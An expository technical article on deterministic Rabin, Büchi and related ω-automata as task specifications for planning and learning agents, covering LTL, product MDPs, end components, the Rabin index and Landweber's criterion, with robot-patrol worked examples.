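# Deterministic Rabin and Büchi Automata as Specifications for Learning Agents, and the Rabin Index

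## Endless tasks and the automata that judge them

An automaton on infinite words, or ω-automaton, is a finite-state machine that reads an endless sequence of symbols and accepts or rejects the sequence as a whole. Logicians introduced them in the 1960s to settle questions of decidability. Computer scientists later used them to specify systems that should never terminate, such as operating systems. Researchers in planning and in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from numerical rewards, now use them to define which of an agent's endless histories count as success. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) lists Rabin and Büchi automata as the most common kinds of ω-automata.

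### A task with no last step

The owner of a robot that patrols a building might want it to visit the charging dock again and again and never enter the stairwell.

A standard finite automaton reads a finite word and accepts it if the run ends in a final state. An endless patrol has no last state, and no finite part of it can settle whether the robot visits the dock again and again. Even if the robot has visited the dock a thousand times by noon, it may keep coming back, which is a success, or never return, which is a failure. Both outcomes are also possible if it has not yet visited the dock. For the task of avoiding the stairwell, a finite history can prove failure, since one step into the stairwell is enough, but it cannot prove that the robot will never take that step.

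A finite automaton still works on endless histories if we change the acceptance test. An automaton that accepts exactly the finite histories ending at the dock can run on an endless history, which it accepts if it passes through its final state infinitely often. *Automata and Reactive Systems* (Thomas, 2003) proves in general that a deterministic automaton for a set U of finite words, under this new test, accepts exactly lim U, the set of infinite words that have infinitely many prefixes in U.

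### Labels, infinite words and temporal logic

A labelling function maps each state of the world to a label, the set of basic facts, or atomic propositions, that hold there. If the two facts are "dock" and "stairwell", a robot at the dock produces the label {dock}, and a robot in a corridor produces the empty label. An endless walk produces an endless sequence of labels, which is the infinite word the automaton reads. A language is a set of infinite words, and a task amounts to the language of all words that fulfil it.

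A language of infinite words is ω-regular if some finite automaton accepts it. Equivalently, it is a finite union of languages U·V^ω, where U and V are regular languages of finite words and V^ω is the set of infinite words formed by joining nonempty words from V. If the robot is always either at the dock or away from it, "visit the dock again and again" is (away* dock)^ω, and "in the end stay at the dock" is (dock + away)* dock^ω. So if any word fulfils an ω-regular task, so does one that eventually repeats a finite block forever.

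People usually write such tasks in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators about time to the "and", "or" and "not" of ordinary logic. A formula is true or false at each position i of a word:

- G φ ("always") holds at i if φ holds at every position from i onwards.
- F φ ("eventually") holds at i if φ holds at i or at some later position.
- X φ ("next") holds at i if φ holds at i + 1.
- φ U ψ ("until") holds at i if ψ holds at i or later, and φ holds at every position before that.

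The two most important combinations are GF and FG. GF dock holds when, for every position, there is a position at or after it where the robot is at the dock, so the robot visits the dock infinitely often. FG dock holds when the robot is at the dock at every step from some position onwards. A robot that alternates forever between the dock and the corridor satisfies GF dock but violates FG dock. The patrol task is GF dock ∧ G ¬stairwell. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) gives FG goal ∧ G ¬trap as a typical requirement, which means reaching a region and staying there while always avoiding another region.

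LTL, unlike automata, cannot define every ω-regular language, because its formulas cannot count modulo a number. For example, no LTL formula defines the ω-regular language (00)*1^ω, in which an even number of zeros comes before an endless run of ones.

### Runs and loops

A deterministic ω-automaton consists of a finite set of states Q, an alphabet Σ, an initial state, a transition function δ: Q × Σ → Q and an acceptance condition. Every word has exactly one run, which starts in the initial state and follows δ letter by letter.

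A two-state automaton is enough to show all the usual acceptance conditions. Without the stairwell, the alphabet has only the letters "dock" and "away". The states, D and A, record the last letter read, and the automaton starts in D. We call its four transitions *stay* (from D to D), *leave* (from D to A), *return* (from A to D) and *roam* (from A to A). *ω-Automata* (Farwer, 2002) uses the same machine with the letters a and b. Including the stairwell requires one more state, a trap that the run enters at the first stairwell label and never leaves.

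On any infinite word, the run eventually uses only transitions that it repeats infinitely often. A loop is the set of all transitions that some run uses infinitely often. For instance, {stay} and {leave, return} are loops, but {stay, leave} is not, because a robot that leaves infinitely often must also return infinitely often. The example has six loops in all.

Every acceptance condition in common use depends only on the loop in which the run ends. Earlier events, such as the thousand visits before noon, can affect the verdict only by steering the run into a particular part of the automaton, as the stairwell trap does. Wilke's *ω-Automata* (2016) builds loops from states instead of transitions and gives each one a positive sign if the automaton accepts runs that end in it and a negative sign otherwise.

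### Six ways to accept

A Büchi condition consists of one set of transitions, Inf, and the automaton accepts if at least one of them occurs infinitely often. With Inf = {stay, return}, the two transitions that read "dock", the example automaton accepts exactly the words that satisfy GF dock. With Inf = {return}, the task is stricter, because a robot that eventually stays at the dock forever fails.

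That second task also shows the advantage of marking transitions. The older convention marks states, and no Büchi marking of these two states specifies the task correctly, because the automaton accepts the parked robot if D is marked and a robot that never comes home if A is marked. Casares (2025), in *Transition-based vs stated-based acceptance for automata over infinite words*, traces the state convention back to Büchi's own work and argues for dropping it. Converting marked states to marked transitions never requires new states, but the reverse conversion may, and finding the smallest number of new states is NP-hard.

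A co-Büchi condition is defined by a set of transitions, Fin, and the automaton accepts a run if every transition in Fin occurs only finitely often. With Fin = {leave, roam}, the task is FG dock, which requires the robot to eventually stay at the dock forever. Fin = {leave, return} gives a looser task, in which the robot must eventually either stay at the dock forever or stay away from it forever.

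A Rabin condition combines the two. It is a list of pairs (Fin₁, Inf₁), …, (Finₖ, Infₖ), and a run that ends in loop L satisfies pair i if

L ∩ Finᵢ = ∅ and L ∩ Infᵢ ≠ ∅.

The automaton accepts if the run satisfies at least one pair. The single pair ({roam}, {leave}) requires the robot to go out infinitely often and, from some time on, never to spend two steps in a row away. In LTL this is GF away ∧ FG(away → X dock). Adding a second pair, ({stay, return}, {roam}), would make the automaton also accept runs in which the robot eventually leaves for good. A Büchi condition is a single Rabin pair with an empty Fin, and a co-Büchi condition is one whose Inf contains every transition. The Rabin index of a language is the smallest number of pairs with which any deterministic Rabin automaton can accept it.

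A Streett condition is the complement of a Rabin condition. For every pair, if some transition in Infᵢ occurs infinitely often, then some transition in Finᵢ must too. As a Streett condition, the pair ({roam}, {leave}) requires that a robot that goes out infinitely often must infinitely often stay out for at least two steps. Streett conditions suit fairness requirements such as "if requests keep coming, grants keep coming", written GF request → GF grant.

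A parity condition gives each transition a number, and the automaton accepts if the least number that occurs infinitely often is even. If roam is numbered 1, leave and return 2, and stay 3, the automaton accepts the same words as it does with the Rabin pair ({roam}, {leave}). Adding one to every number swaps acceptance and rejection, so complementing the automaton requires no other change. A parity condition is in effect a Rabin condition whose sets form a chain Fin₁ ⊂ Inf₁ ⊂ Fin₂ ⊂ Inf₂ and so on.

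A Muller condition lists the accepted loops. For the same task, the list contains {leave, return} and {stay, leave, return}. Muller conditions can express any choice of loops, but the list may grow exponentially with the size of the automaton.

The table sets out the verdicts on all six loops. The parity and Muller conditions just described agree with the Rabin column.

| Loop in which the run ends | Büchi, Inf = {stay, return} | Co-Büchi, Fin = {leave, roam} | Rabin, ({roam}, {leave}) | Streett, same pair |
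|---|---|---|---|---|
| {stay} | accept | accept | reject | accept |
| {roam} | reject | reject | reject | accept |
| {leave, return} | accept | reject | accept | reject |
| {stay, leave, return} | accept | reject | accept | reject |
| {leave, return, roam} | accept | reject | reject | accept |
| all four transitions | accept | reject | reject | accept |

Farwer shows that under a Rabin condition, if two loops are rejecting and their union is also a loop, then the union is rejecting. If the union satisfied some pair, it would avoid that pair's Fin and meet its Inf. Both loops would then avoid Fin, and at least one would meet Inf and therefore be accepting, which is a contradiction. Muller conditions do not have this restriction. Streett conditions obey the dual rule, under which unions of accepting loops are accepting.

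The restriction matters in the example if the owner wants both stay and roam to occur infinitely often. The loops {stay, leave, return} and {leave, return, roam} must then be rejecting, while their union, which contains all four transitions, must be accepting. No Rabin condition on these two states can do this, however many pairs it has. With more states, even a Büchi condition is enough, provided the extra states record which of the two transitions the run still has to take. A type of automaton can therefore express more when states can be added than it can on a fixed set of states.

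### The same pair under other names

Notation for Rabin pairs varies between papers. Farwer writes (E, F), Wilke writes (L, U), and Hahn and colleagues write (B, G). Boker's *Why These Automata Types?* (2018) also uses (B, G), for "bad" and "good". All four put the set that must be visited only finitely often first. *The Complexity of Simplifying ω-Automata through the Alternating Cycle Decomposition* (2024) uses (𝔤, 𝔯), for green and red, with the set that must be visited infinitely often first. The names Fin and Inf avoid this confusion because they show which set an accepting run visits finitely often and which it visits infinitely often.

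Streett pairs are easier to misread. Farwer keeps the pair as it stands and negates the Rabin condition, which is the convention used above. The set called Fin may then recur in an accepting run, because its name describes its role in the Rabin condition. In Wilke's and Boker's definitions, a run that visits the first set of a Streett pair infinitely often must also visit the second infinitely often. Copying a list of pairs between Farwer's definition and theirs changes the language. The co-Büchi condition also has two forms. Boker lists the states that a run must eventually avoid, and Wilke lists the states in which it must eventually remain.

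### Which automata can express every ω-regular task

A nondeterministic automaton may have several possible transitions for the same state and letter, and hence many runs on one word. It accepts the word if at least one run is accepting. A nondeterministic Büchi automaton for FG dock needs two states. It can read any letter in the first state, and on any "dock" it may move to the second, which is accepting and can read only "dock". The move is a guess that the robot will stay at the dock from then on. If the guess is premature, the next "away" ends that run, but another run may have stayed in the first state longer.

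Nondeterministic Büchi automata recognise all ω-regular languages, as do deterministic Rabin, Streett, parity and Muller automata. Deterministic Büchi automata recognise only some of them, and FG dock is the standard example of a language they miss. Co-Büchi automata, whether deterministic or not, also recognise only some ω-regular languages.

McNaughton's theorem states that every nondeterministic Büchi automaton has an equivalent deterministic Muller automaton. For finite words, it is easy to make an automaton deterministic by tracking the set of all states it could be in. This method fails on infinite words, as the two-state guesser shows when it reads the word in which "dock" and "away" alternate forever. After every "dock", the set of possible states contains the accepting state, so a machine that tracks sets records acceptance infinitely often. But every run that jumps to the accepting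 state ends one letter later, and the only run that continues forever never jumps. A correct construction has to check that the visits to accepting states belong to a single run.

Converting a nondeterministic Büchi automaton to a deterministic Rabin automaton can greatly increase the number of states. Farwer presents a family of nondeterministic Büchi automata whose size grows in proportion to n, while every equivalent deterministic Rabin automaton has at least n! states. Converting between deterministic types can also add many states. The standard conversion turns a Muller automaton with n states into a Rabin automaton with up to n · n! states and n pairs, because the new states must record the order in which the old ones last appeared. According to *History-Deterministic Parity Automata* (2025), however, a parity automaton converts to the other types without any new states, and parity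 is the simplest condition with which deterministic automata capture every ω-regular language.

Büchi introduced his automata in 1962 to decide which statements are true in a logic of the natural numbers with variables for both numbers and sets of numbers. Muller reached a similar idea in 1963 while studying asynchronous switching circuits. McNaughton proved his theorem in 1966. In 1969 Landweber showed that the languages of deterministic Büchi automata are exactly the sets lim U for regular U. That same year, Rabin extended Büchi's decidability result from sequences to infinite trees.

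### The world in which the agent acts

An automaton accepts or rejects words, which an agent generates by acting in a world. That world is usually modelled as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a finite set of states S, a finite set of actions, a labelling function, and, for each state s and available action a, a probability distribution T(s, a) over the next state that depends only on s and a. A policy, or strategy, maps the history so far to an action, possibly at random. Fixing a policy and a starting state determines the probability of every event about infinite runs of the MDP. The policy's success probability is the probability that the run's label sequence belongs to the language of the task, and an optimal policy maximizes this probability.

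Under this measure, a small risk repeated forever can reduce the success probability to 0. Suppose the task is GF dock, and at the dock the robot chooses between a safe long round and a short round on which a door jams with probability 1/10 and locks the robot out forever. A policy that always takes the short round completes n rounds with probability 0.9ⁿ, which tends to zero, so its success probability is 0. Taking the short round once and the long round from then on gives 0.9, and taking only the long round gives 1.

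Policies are judged by their probability of acceptance, regardless of how often accepting transitions occur. Hahn and colleagues compare a policy that is sure to produce an accepting transition every ten steps with one that, with probability 0.5, does not accept and otherwise produces an accepting transition at every step. The first policy is better because it is certain to accept, but a learner rewarded at each accepting transition may well prefer the second.

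## Why planners combine the world with a deterministic automaton

A policy may depend on the whole history, and histories grow without limit, so a planner cannot search through all policies directly. Planners usually run the automaton alongside the world instead. The world's state and the automaton's state together contain everything about the past that matters for the task, so planning becomes a calculation on a finite MDP. Planners use deterministic automata because this method works only if past events determine the automaton's next state.

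### Guessing before the coin lands

Suppose a robot presses a button to toss a fair coin, and a screen then shows the result forever. The label is "start" before the toss and the result, "heads" or "tails", at every later step. Both outcomes satisfy the task X(G heads ∨ G tails), so the success probability is 1.

A nondeterministic Büchi automaton with three states accepts this language. On "start" it moves either to state H, where it can read only "heads", or to state T, where it can read only "tails", and the loops at H and T are accepting. If we combine this automaton with the world naively, the agent has to choose the automaton's move along with its own action, before the coin lands. If it chooses H and the coin shows tails, the automaton has no valid move and the run fails. The best success probability in the combined model is therefore 1/2. With ten tosses in a row and a guess before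 each, it would be 1/1024, although the true value would still be 1.

A naive product never overstates the success probability, because an accepting run in it contains an accepting run of the automaton on the word the world produced. The product can understate the probability because, as Hahn and colleagues point out, resolving the automaton's choices optimally would require access to future events.

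A deterministic automaton for the coin task moves to a waiting state on "start" and goes to H or T only after reading the result. The agent therefore has nothing to guess, and the combined model gives the correct probability of 1. Planners usually use deterministic Rabin automata because deterministic Büchi automata, though simpler, cannot express tasks such as FG dock. Some restricted forms of guessing, such as those in suitable limit-deterministic automata, are also safe in MDPs.

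### The product MDP

Take an MDP with states S, initial state s₀, transition probabilities T and labelling function L, and a deterministic Rabin automaton with states Q, initial state q₀ and transition function δ. The states of the product MDP are the pairs (s, q), and it starts in (s₀, q₀). The agent has the same actions in (s, q) as in s, and the transition probabilities are

T×((s, q), a)((s′, q′)) = T(s, a)(s′) if q′ = δ(q, L(s)), and 0 otherwise.

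The world changes state as before, and the automaton updates by reading the label of the state the agent leaves. A product transition belongs to Finᵢ or Infᵢ if its automaton transition does.

Every run of the world corresponds to exactly one run of the product, with the same probability. A policy's success probability is therefore the probability that the product run satisfies at least one Rabin pair. The agent carries out a product policy in the world by tracking the automaton's state.

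In some planners, the automaton reads the label of the state that the agent enters. *LTL Control in Uncertain Environments with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees* (Ding, Smith and colleagues, 2011) and *Control of Probabilistic Systems under Dynamic, Partially Known Environments* (2012) both use this convention. Their products start in (s₀, δ(q₀, L(s₀))) because the automaton has already read the first label. The automaton reads the same word as it would if it read the label of the state that the agent leaves, but it is one step ahead.

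For a worked example, consider a building with a lobby, a hall, a west room, an east room, a kitchen and a closet. The robot must visit both rooms again and again, and it may use the kitchen as a shortcut only finitely often. In LTL, this is

GF west ∧ GF east ∧ FG ¬kitchen.

An automaton with two states is enough. It starts in W, where it waits for a visit to the west room, and moves to E when it reads "west". In E it waits for a visit to the east room and moves back to W when it reads "east". Every other label leaves the state unchanged. The single Rabin pair has Fin = {the transitions that read "kitchen"} and Inf = {the transition from E to W}.

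The robot starts in the lobby, where it can take a ramp or an unreliable lift to the hall. Either route may leave it locked in the closet forever. The product has 6 × 2 = 12 states, and the robot can reach nine of them.

| Product state | Actions and results |
|---|---|
| (lobby, W) | ramp: (hall, W) with probability 0.8, (closet, W) with 0.2; lift: (hall, W) with 0.5, (lobby, W) with 0.4, (closet, W) with 0.1 |
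| (closet, W) | wait: (closet, W) |
| (hall, W) | go west: (west, W); go east: (east, W) |
| (west, W) | go back: (hall, E); take the shortcut: (kitchen, E) |
| (east, W) | go back: (hall, W) |
| (hall, E) | go west: (west, E); go east: (east, E) |
| (west, E) | go back: (hall, E); take the shortcut: (kitchen, E) |
| (kitchen, E) | go on: (east, E), a transition in Fin |
| (east, E) | go back: (hall, W), a transition in Inf |

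The hall appears twice in the product, so a policy defined there can send the robot west from (hall, W) and east from (hall, E). A policy that always takes the same action in the same place fails at this task because it either keeps visiting only one of the rooms or reaches both by passing through the kitchen on every round.

### Where a run settles

An end component consists of a set of states and, for each of them, a nonempty set of actions. No chosen action can lead out of the set, and the chosen actions connect every state to every other. In the patrol product, the closet is an end component by itself. The states (hall, W) and (east, W) form another, because the robot can move between them forever. The lobby belongs to no end component, because either action may take the robot out of it permanently.

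Luca de Alfaro showed in his 1997 thesis *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Systems* that, under any policy, the states a run visits infinitely often, together with the actions it takes infinitely often in them, form an end component with probability 1.

Suppose a run takes action a in state s infinitely often, and a leads to s′ with probability p > 0. The probability of missing s′ on all of the next n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ, which tends to zero, so with probability 1 the run also visits s′ infinitely often. The recurring actions therefore cannot lead out of the set of recurring states. These states are also connected, because the run keeps returning to each of them.

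Conversely, an agent inside an end component can follow a policy that, with probability 1, keeps it there forever and takes every action in the component infinitely often.

End components play the same role in the product as loops do in the automaton. The end component in which a run settles determines which transitions recur, and therefore whether the automaton accepts the run. The run satisfies pair i if the component contains no transition in Finᵢ and at least one in Infᵢ. A component that meets this condition is called an accepting end component.

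*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) gives an example in which a car must visit a petrol station exactly once. The automaton tracks whether the car has visited zero times, once or more than once. The product has five end components, and only the one in which the car waits away from the station after a single visit is accepting. Waiting in the same place fails if the car has not yet visited the station or has visited it more than once.

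### The planning algorithm

These facts reduce the task to reaching a suitable set of states. The planner proceeds as follows:

1. Translate the task into a deterministic Rabin automaton and build the product.
2. For each pair i, delete every action that can produce a transition in Finᵢ, along with any action that can lead to a state with no actions left.
3. Find the maximal end components of what remains, meaning those that no larger end component contains, and keep the ones with a transition in Infᵢ.
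4. Let B be the set of all states in the components kept for any pair.
5. Find a policy that maximizes the probability of reaching B, and inside B follow a policy that satisfies the pair in question.

Step 2 removes an action even if only one of its possible outcomes is in Finᵢ. If the agent took that action infinitely often, that outcome would also occur infinitely often with probability 1.

The highest probability of success that a policy can achieve equals the highest probability of reaching B. No policy can do better, because a successful run settles, with probability 1, in an end component that satisfies some pair i. Step 2 leaves this component intact, so it lies inside a maximal end component that step 3 keeps, and the run has reached B. A policy can achieve this probability because, from any state of B, it can stay in the component and use a transition in Infᵢ infinitely often.

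In the patrol example, deleting Fin leaves (kitchen, E) without an action, so we also delete the shortcuts leading to it. The two hall, two west and two east states remain connected, contain the transition in Inf, and together form B. Without the deletion, the maximal end component would include the kitchen and fail the test for Fin, even though the robot can patrol without going there.

It remains to choose between the ramp and the lift. The standard method is a linear program. Let x_p be the best probability of reaching B from product state p, with x_p = 1 in B and x_p = 0 in states that cannot reach B. The program minimizes the sum of all x_p subject to

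x_p ≥ Σ T×(p, a)(t) · x_t for every remaining state p and action a,

where the sum runs over the next states t. For the lobby, the ramp gives x ≥ 0.8, and the lift gives x ≥ 0.5 + 0.4x, or x ≥ 5/6. The robot should therefore keep trying the lift, although a single attempt takes it to the hall only half the time.

Ding and colleagues then choose in each state any action for which the inequality holds with equality. But if the robot could also wait in the lobby, waiting would satisfy this rule, since it gives x = x, and a robot that always waited would never reach the hall. The planner should therefore choose, from the actions that give equality, one that has a chance of bringing the agent closer to B.

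The algorithm takes polynomial time in the size of the product. An MDP may have exponentially many end components, but the planner needs only the maximal ones, which are disjoint. Once the planner has removed the states in Finᵢ, enlarging a component can only help it satisfy pair i. According to the bounds Ding and colleagues cite, finding the maximal end components takes at most quadratic time in the size of the product, and solving the linear program takes polynomial time. Each additional Rabin pair requires another search for components.

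### Rabin, Streett and memory

Inside B, the policy has to keep producing transitions in Inf. Ding and colleagues do this by having the agent take all the actions of the accepting component in turn. Their pseudocode picks the action by the number of time steps so far, so the agent may never take some actions. On the patrol, the robot is in the hall at every second step. If both hall states list "go west" before "go east", it picks the same direction every time and visits only one room. A separate counter for each state would fix this.

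With a Rabin condition, the agent needs no counters. It can choose a single transition in Infᵢ, from a state p under an action a. It always takes a in p, and in every other state of the component it takes an action that has a positive probability of bringing it a step closer to p. The agent then returns to p infinitely often with probability 1, and a produces the chosen transition infinitely often. No transition in Finᵢ can occur, because step 2 deleted the actions that could cause one.

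Components for different pairs may overlap, and an agent that keeps switching between two of them could fail to satisfy either pair. To avoid this, the planner can number the components and have the agent follow, in each state, the strategy for the lowest-numbered component that contains that state. The number then never increases, so the agent eventually stays with one component.

An optimal policy for a Rabin condition therefore needs no randomness and no memory beyond the product state. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* proves the related result that every accepting end component contains an accepting end component with a single action per state. For the patrol, the policy is to take the lift from the lobby, go west from (hall, W), go east from (hall, E), and always return to the hall.

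A Streett condition can require more memory. Without the kitchen, the task is to keep visiting both rooms forever. A one-state Streett automaton can specify this task with two pairs. Inf contains every transition in both pairs, while Fin contains the transitions that read "west" in one pair and those that read "east" in the other. Since a Streett condition requires Fin to recur whenever Inf does, the robot has to visit both rooms infinitely often.

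The product with a one-state automaton is a copy of the world, so the hall appears only once. A deterministic policy without further memory always takes the robot from the hall to the same room and fails. The robot can instead remember which room comes next, which takes n memory values for n rooms, or choose a room at random each time, which visits all of them infinitely often with probability 1.

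The Rabin automaton still requires this memory, but it stores the same information in W and E, where the product already tracks it.

Converting a deterministic Streett automaton with n states to a deterministic Rabin automaton can require on the order of 2^(n log n) states, and so can the opposite conversion. Boker (2017) shows in *Rabin vs. Streett Automata* that 2n² states are enough if the Rabin automaton may be nondeterministic, but the number of pairs can then grow exponentially. Planners also cannot generally use a nondeterministic automaton in a product.

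The advantage of a Rabin condition over a Streett condition is that the resulting policy is a simple table with one action for each product state. Speed alone does not explain the preference, since planners can also handle Streett conditions in an MDP in polynomial time. If a maximal end component contains transitions in Infᵢ but none in Finᵢ, the planner deletes the actions that can produce Infᵢ and looks for end components again. Each round removes at least one action, so the process soon ends.

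### The cost of translating LTL

An algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the size of the product can still be slow, because the number of states of a deterministic Rabin automaton is, in the worst case, doubly exponential in the length of the LTL formula. The classical translation first turns the formula into a nondeterministic Büchi automaton, which may have exponentially many states. Making this automaton deterministic can increase the number of states exponentially again.

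No translation can avoid this growth for every formula. Suppose a robot scans n-bit parcel codes until a bell rings, then scans one more. The task succeeds if the last code matches an earlier one. An LTL formula can express this by comparing the two codes bit by bit, and its length grows roughly as n². When the bell rings, the state of a deterministic automaton must record which of the 2ⁿ possible codes have been scanned. There are 2^(2ⁿ) sets of codes, and each needs its own state. This is because any two sets differ in at least one code, and scanning that code last would satisfy the task for one set but not the other. Four-bit codes therefore need at least 65,536 states, and five-bit codes more than four billion.

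The automaton's size is at most doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Ding and colleagues state this bound in terms of the number of atomic propositions, which is incorrect because the formulas X p, X X p, X X X p and so on all use one proposition but need ever larger automata.

Typical tasks are much easier than the worst case. Ding and colleagues cite 2006 experiments by Klein and Baier in which many formulas gave far smaller automata. Ding and colleagues also suggest deleting transitions whose labels cannot occur in the robot's environment, then removing the states that become unreachable. On the patrol, for instance, no place is labeled both "west" and "east", so transitions that require both can be deleted.

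Several programs translate LTL to deterministic automata. Klein's ltl2dstar produces Rabin and Streett automata. Rabinizer 4, which Křetínský, Meggendorfer, Sickert and Ziegler presented in 2018, produces several kinds without first building a nondeterministic Büchi automaton.

### Early planners

The method came to robotics from probabilistic model checking, a way to calculate the probability that a system meets its specification. Ding and colleagues adapted it in 2011 to compute control policies for arbitrary LTL tasks. Their robot may move to an unintended region. Because it also discovers what is true of a region only on arrival, they include its observation in the MDP state, so a region with two possible observations becomes two states.

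In one case study, a robot picks up surveillance orders. Each order requires it to observe an event in region 7 or, with probability 0.4, in region 9, before it returns for the next order. The robot always sees the event in region 7, but it sees the one in region 9 on 80% of visits. The world has 15 states and the automaton produced by ltl2dstar has 52, so their product has 780 states. A 2.5 GHz laptop took about seven seconds to find a policy. The policy succeeds with probability 1 because the robot can return to region 9 until it sees the event.

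Much of that product's size came from the translation. If acceptance were defined on transitions, four automaton states would be enough for this task: one for no outstanding order, two for an outstanding order (one per region), and a trap state for picking up a new order too soon. Inf would contain the transitions that read a permitted pickup.

Success probability alone does not distinguish between policies that all succeed with probability 1, even if one takes far longer over each round. *MDP Optimal Control under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Ding, Smith and colleagues, 2011) therefore also minimizes the average cost between visits to a chosen kind of place. In its example, a robot must repeatedly pick up items and drop them off before collecting more. From one starting policy, the algorithm reduced the average cost per pickup from 330 to 62.4. In three of the ten world states, the best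 action depends on whether the robot has an item to deliver, which the automaton's state records. The algorithm can stop before finding an optimal policy, leaving one that fulfils the task at a higher cost.

Wolff, Topcu and Murray (2011), in *Robust Control of Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Temporal Logic Specifications*, assume that the planner knows only a set containing the transition probabilities and maximizes the worst-case probability of success over that set. They again combine the world with an automaton, then apply a robust form of dynamic programming. Getting within ε of the best worst-case value takes O(log 1/ε) times as long as the ordinary method. End components depend only on which transitions are possible, so uncertainty about the size of the positive probabilities doesn't change them. An agent that doesn't know the probabilities at all has to learn from experience.

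Each of the two case studies by Ding and colleagues needed only one Rabin pair. The automaton for the delivery task had 13 states, and the one for the surveillance task had 52.

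## What one acceptance pair can express

The four-state surveillance automaton has one pair with an empty Fin, so it is a deterministic Büchi automaton. The pair for the patrol with the kitchen must have a nonempty Fin, no matter how many states the automaton has, because no deterministic Büchi automaton can express a requirement such as FG ¬kitchen.

### Why FG a has no deterministic Büchi automaton

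Thomas proves that no deterministic Büchi automaton recognises the set of binary words that eventually contain only zeros, and the same argument works for any task of the form FG a. For example, if a deterministic Büchi automaton recognised FG dock, we could build a word that it wrongly accepts.

1. Let the automaton read "dock" forever. The task succeeds, so the run uses an accepting transition, say within the first n₁ letters.
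2. Now let it read "dock" n₁ times, "away" once, and then "dock" forever. One absence does no harm, so the task still succeeds, and the run must use another accepting transition after the "away", say within n₂ letters.
3. Insert a second "away" at that point and continue with "dock" forever. The run uses a further accepting transition, within n₃ letters of the second absence.
4. Repeat this without end.

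The result is the word dock^n₁ away dock^n₂ away dock^n₃ away …. The run on this word takes an accepting transition in every block of "dock" letters, so the automaton accepts the word even though the robot leaves the dock infinitely often.

The proof depends on determinism. When we change the word from some point onwards, the run up to that point stays the same, so the accepting transitions already taken still count. The proof doesn't apply to the nondeterministic automaton for FG dock, because that automaton can guess at a different moment on each word. Its accepting runs on two words may therefore differ even where the words agree.

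The word can be periodic. If the automaton has n states, reading "dock" n times makes the run complete at least one cycle. That cycle must contain an accepting transition, because the task would succeed if the robot stayed at the dock forever. The automaton therefore wrongly accepts (dockⁿ away)^ω. For example, a robot that repeatedly spends a thousand steps at the dock and then leaves for one step rules out every automaton with up to a thousand states.

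### Landweber's criterion

The proof alternates between an accepting loop, {stay}, and a rejecting loop that contains it, {stay, leave, return}. By Landweber's theorem, such a pair of loops is the only obstacle to a deterministic Büchi automaton. Given any deterministic Muller automaton for a language, with all its states reachable, the language has a deterministic Büchi automaton exactly when every loop in the Muller automaton that contains an accepting loop is also accepting.

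To see that the condition is necessary, suppose an accepting loop S lies inside a rejecting loop S′, and some deterministic Büchi automaton recognizes the language. We can build a word that takes the Muller automaton to a state on S and then round S until the Büchi automaton uses an accepting transition. This must happen eventually, because going round S forever would give a word in the language. The word then takes the Muller automaton once through all of S′ and back to the same state, and the two steps repeat forever. The Büchi automaton accepts this word because it uses accepting transitions infinitely often. But the Muller automaton goes through all of S′ infinitely often, so the word is not in the language, which is a contradiction.

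For the other direction, we build a Büchi automaton that follows the Muller automaton and records the set R of transitions used since the last reset. Whenever R contains an accepting loop, the automaton takes an accepting transition and resets R to the empty set. If the Muller run ends in an accepting loop, it keeps using every transition of that loop, so R is reset infinitely often. Conversely, suppose R is reset infinitely often. Since there are only finitely many loops, some accepting loop F is contained in R at infinitely many resets. The run therefore uses every transition of F infinitely often, so the loop it ends in contains F and is accepting by the condition.

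GF dock meets the criterion because its only rejecting loop in the two-state automaton for "dock" and "away" is {roam}, which contains no other loop. FG dock fails it because of the two loops used in the proof above.

The task "every request is eventually answered", written G(request → F grant), needs an automaton with an idle state and a waiting state. The automaton moves to the waiting state when it reads a request without a grant, and returns to the idle state at the next grant. A run is rejecting if it eventually stays in the waiting state forever. Any loop inside a rejecting loop also stays in the waiting state, so no rejecting loop contains an accepting one. The task has a deterministic Büchi automaton, whose accepting transitions are those that end in the idle state.

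The Büchi automaton built from R may have exponentially more states than the Muller automaton. *From Muller to Parity and Rabin Automata* (Casares, Colcombet and colleagues, 2024) shows that no new states are needed if we start from a deterministic Rabin automaton. It is enough to mark as accepting every transition that lies in no rejecting loop. A rejecting loop then contains no marked transition. Suppose an accepting loop also contained none. Each of its transitions would lie in a rejecting loop, and the union of these rejecting loops would be a loop containing the accepting one. This union would be rejecting under a Rabin condition, but under Landweber's criterion no rejecting loop can contain an accepting loop.

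Swapping acceptance and rejection gives the criterion for deterministic co-Büchi automata: every loop inside an accepting loop must be accepting. FG dock meets this criterion, but GF dock does not, because the accepting loop of all four transitions contains the rejecting loop {roam}.

### Manna and Pnueli's classes

*A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties* (Manna and Pnueli, 1990) sorts tasks by how many finite prefixes of a history must be "good". In the table, U is the set of good finite words. The last column applies to ω-regular tasks.

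| Class | A history succeeds if | Robot task | Deterministic Büchi automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | all its prefixes are in U | never enter the stairwell: G ¬stairwell | always |
| Guarantee | at least one prefix is in U | reach the dock: F dock | always |
| Obligation | it meets a Boolean combination of safety and guarantee conditions | reach the dock and never enter the stairwell: F dock ∧ G ¬stairwell | always |
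| Recurrence | infinitely many prefixes are in U | keep returning to the dock: GF dock | always |
| Persistence | all but finitely many prefixes are in U | eventually stay out of the corridor: FG ¬corridor | only if the task is also an obligation |
| Reactivity | it meets a Boolean combination of recurrence and persistence conditions | keep returning to the dock and eventually stay out of the corridor: GF dock ∧ FG ¬corridor | only if the task is also a recurrence task |

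Obligation contains safety and guarantee, recurrence and persistence both contain obligation, and reactivity contains all the other classes. Every ω-regular language is a reactivity language. Manna and Pnueli credit Landweber with the main results on the lower classes and Wagner with analyzing the complete hierarchy in 1979.

The recurrence condition is the definition of lim U, so the ω-regular recurrence languages are exactly those with a deterministic Büchi automaton. By complementation, the persistence languages are exactly those with a deterministic co-Büchi automaton. Simpler Büchi automata suffice for safety and guarantee tasks. For a safety task, every transition can be accepting until the first bad prefix sends the automaton into a rejecting trap. For a guarantee task, the first good prefix sends it into an accepting state that it never leaves. *Monitorability of ω-regular languages*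 (2010) calls guarantee languages "co-safety" languages.

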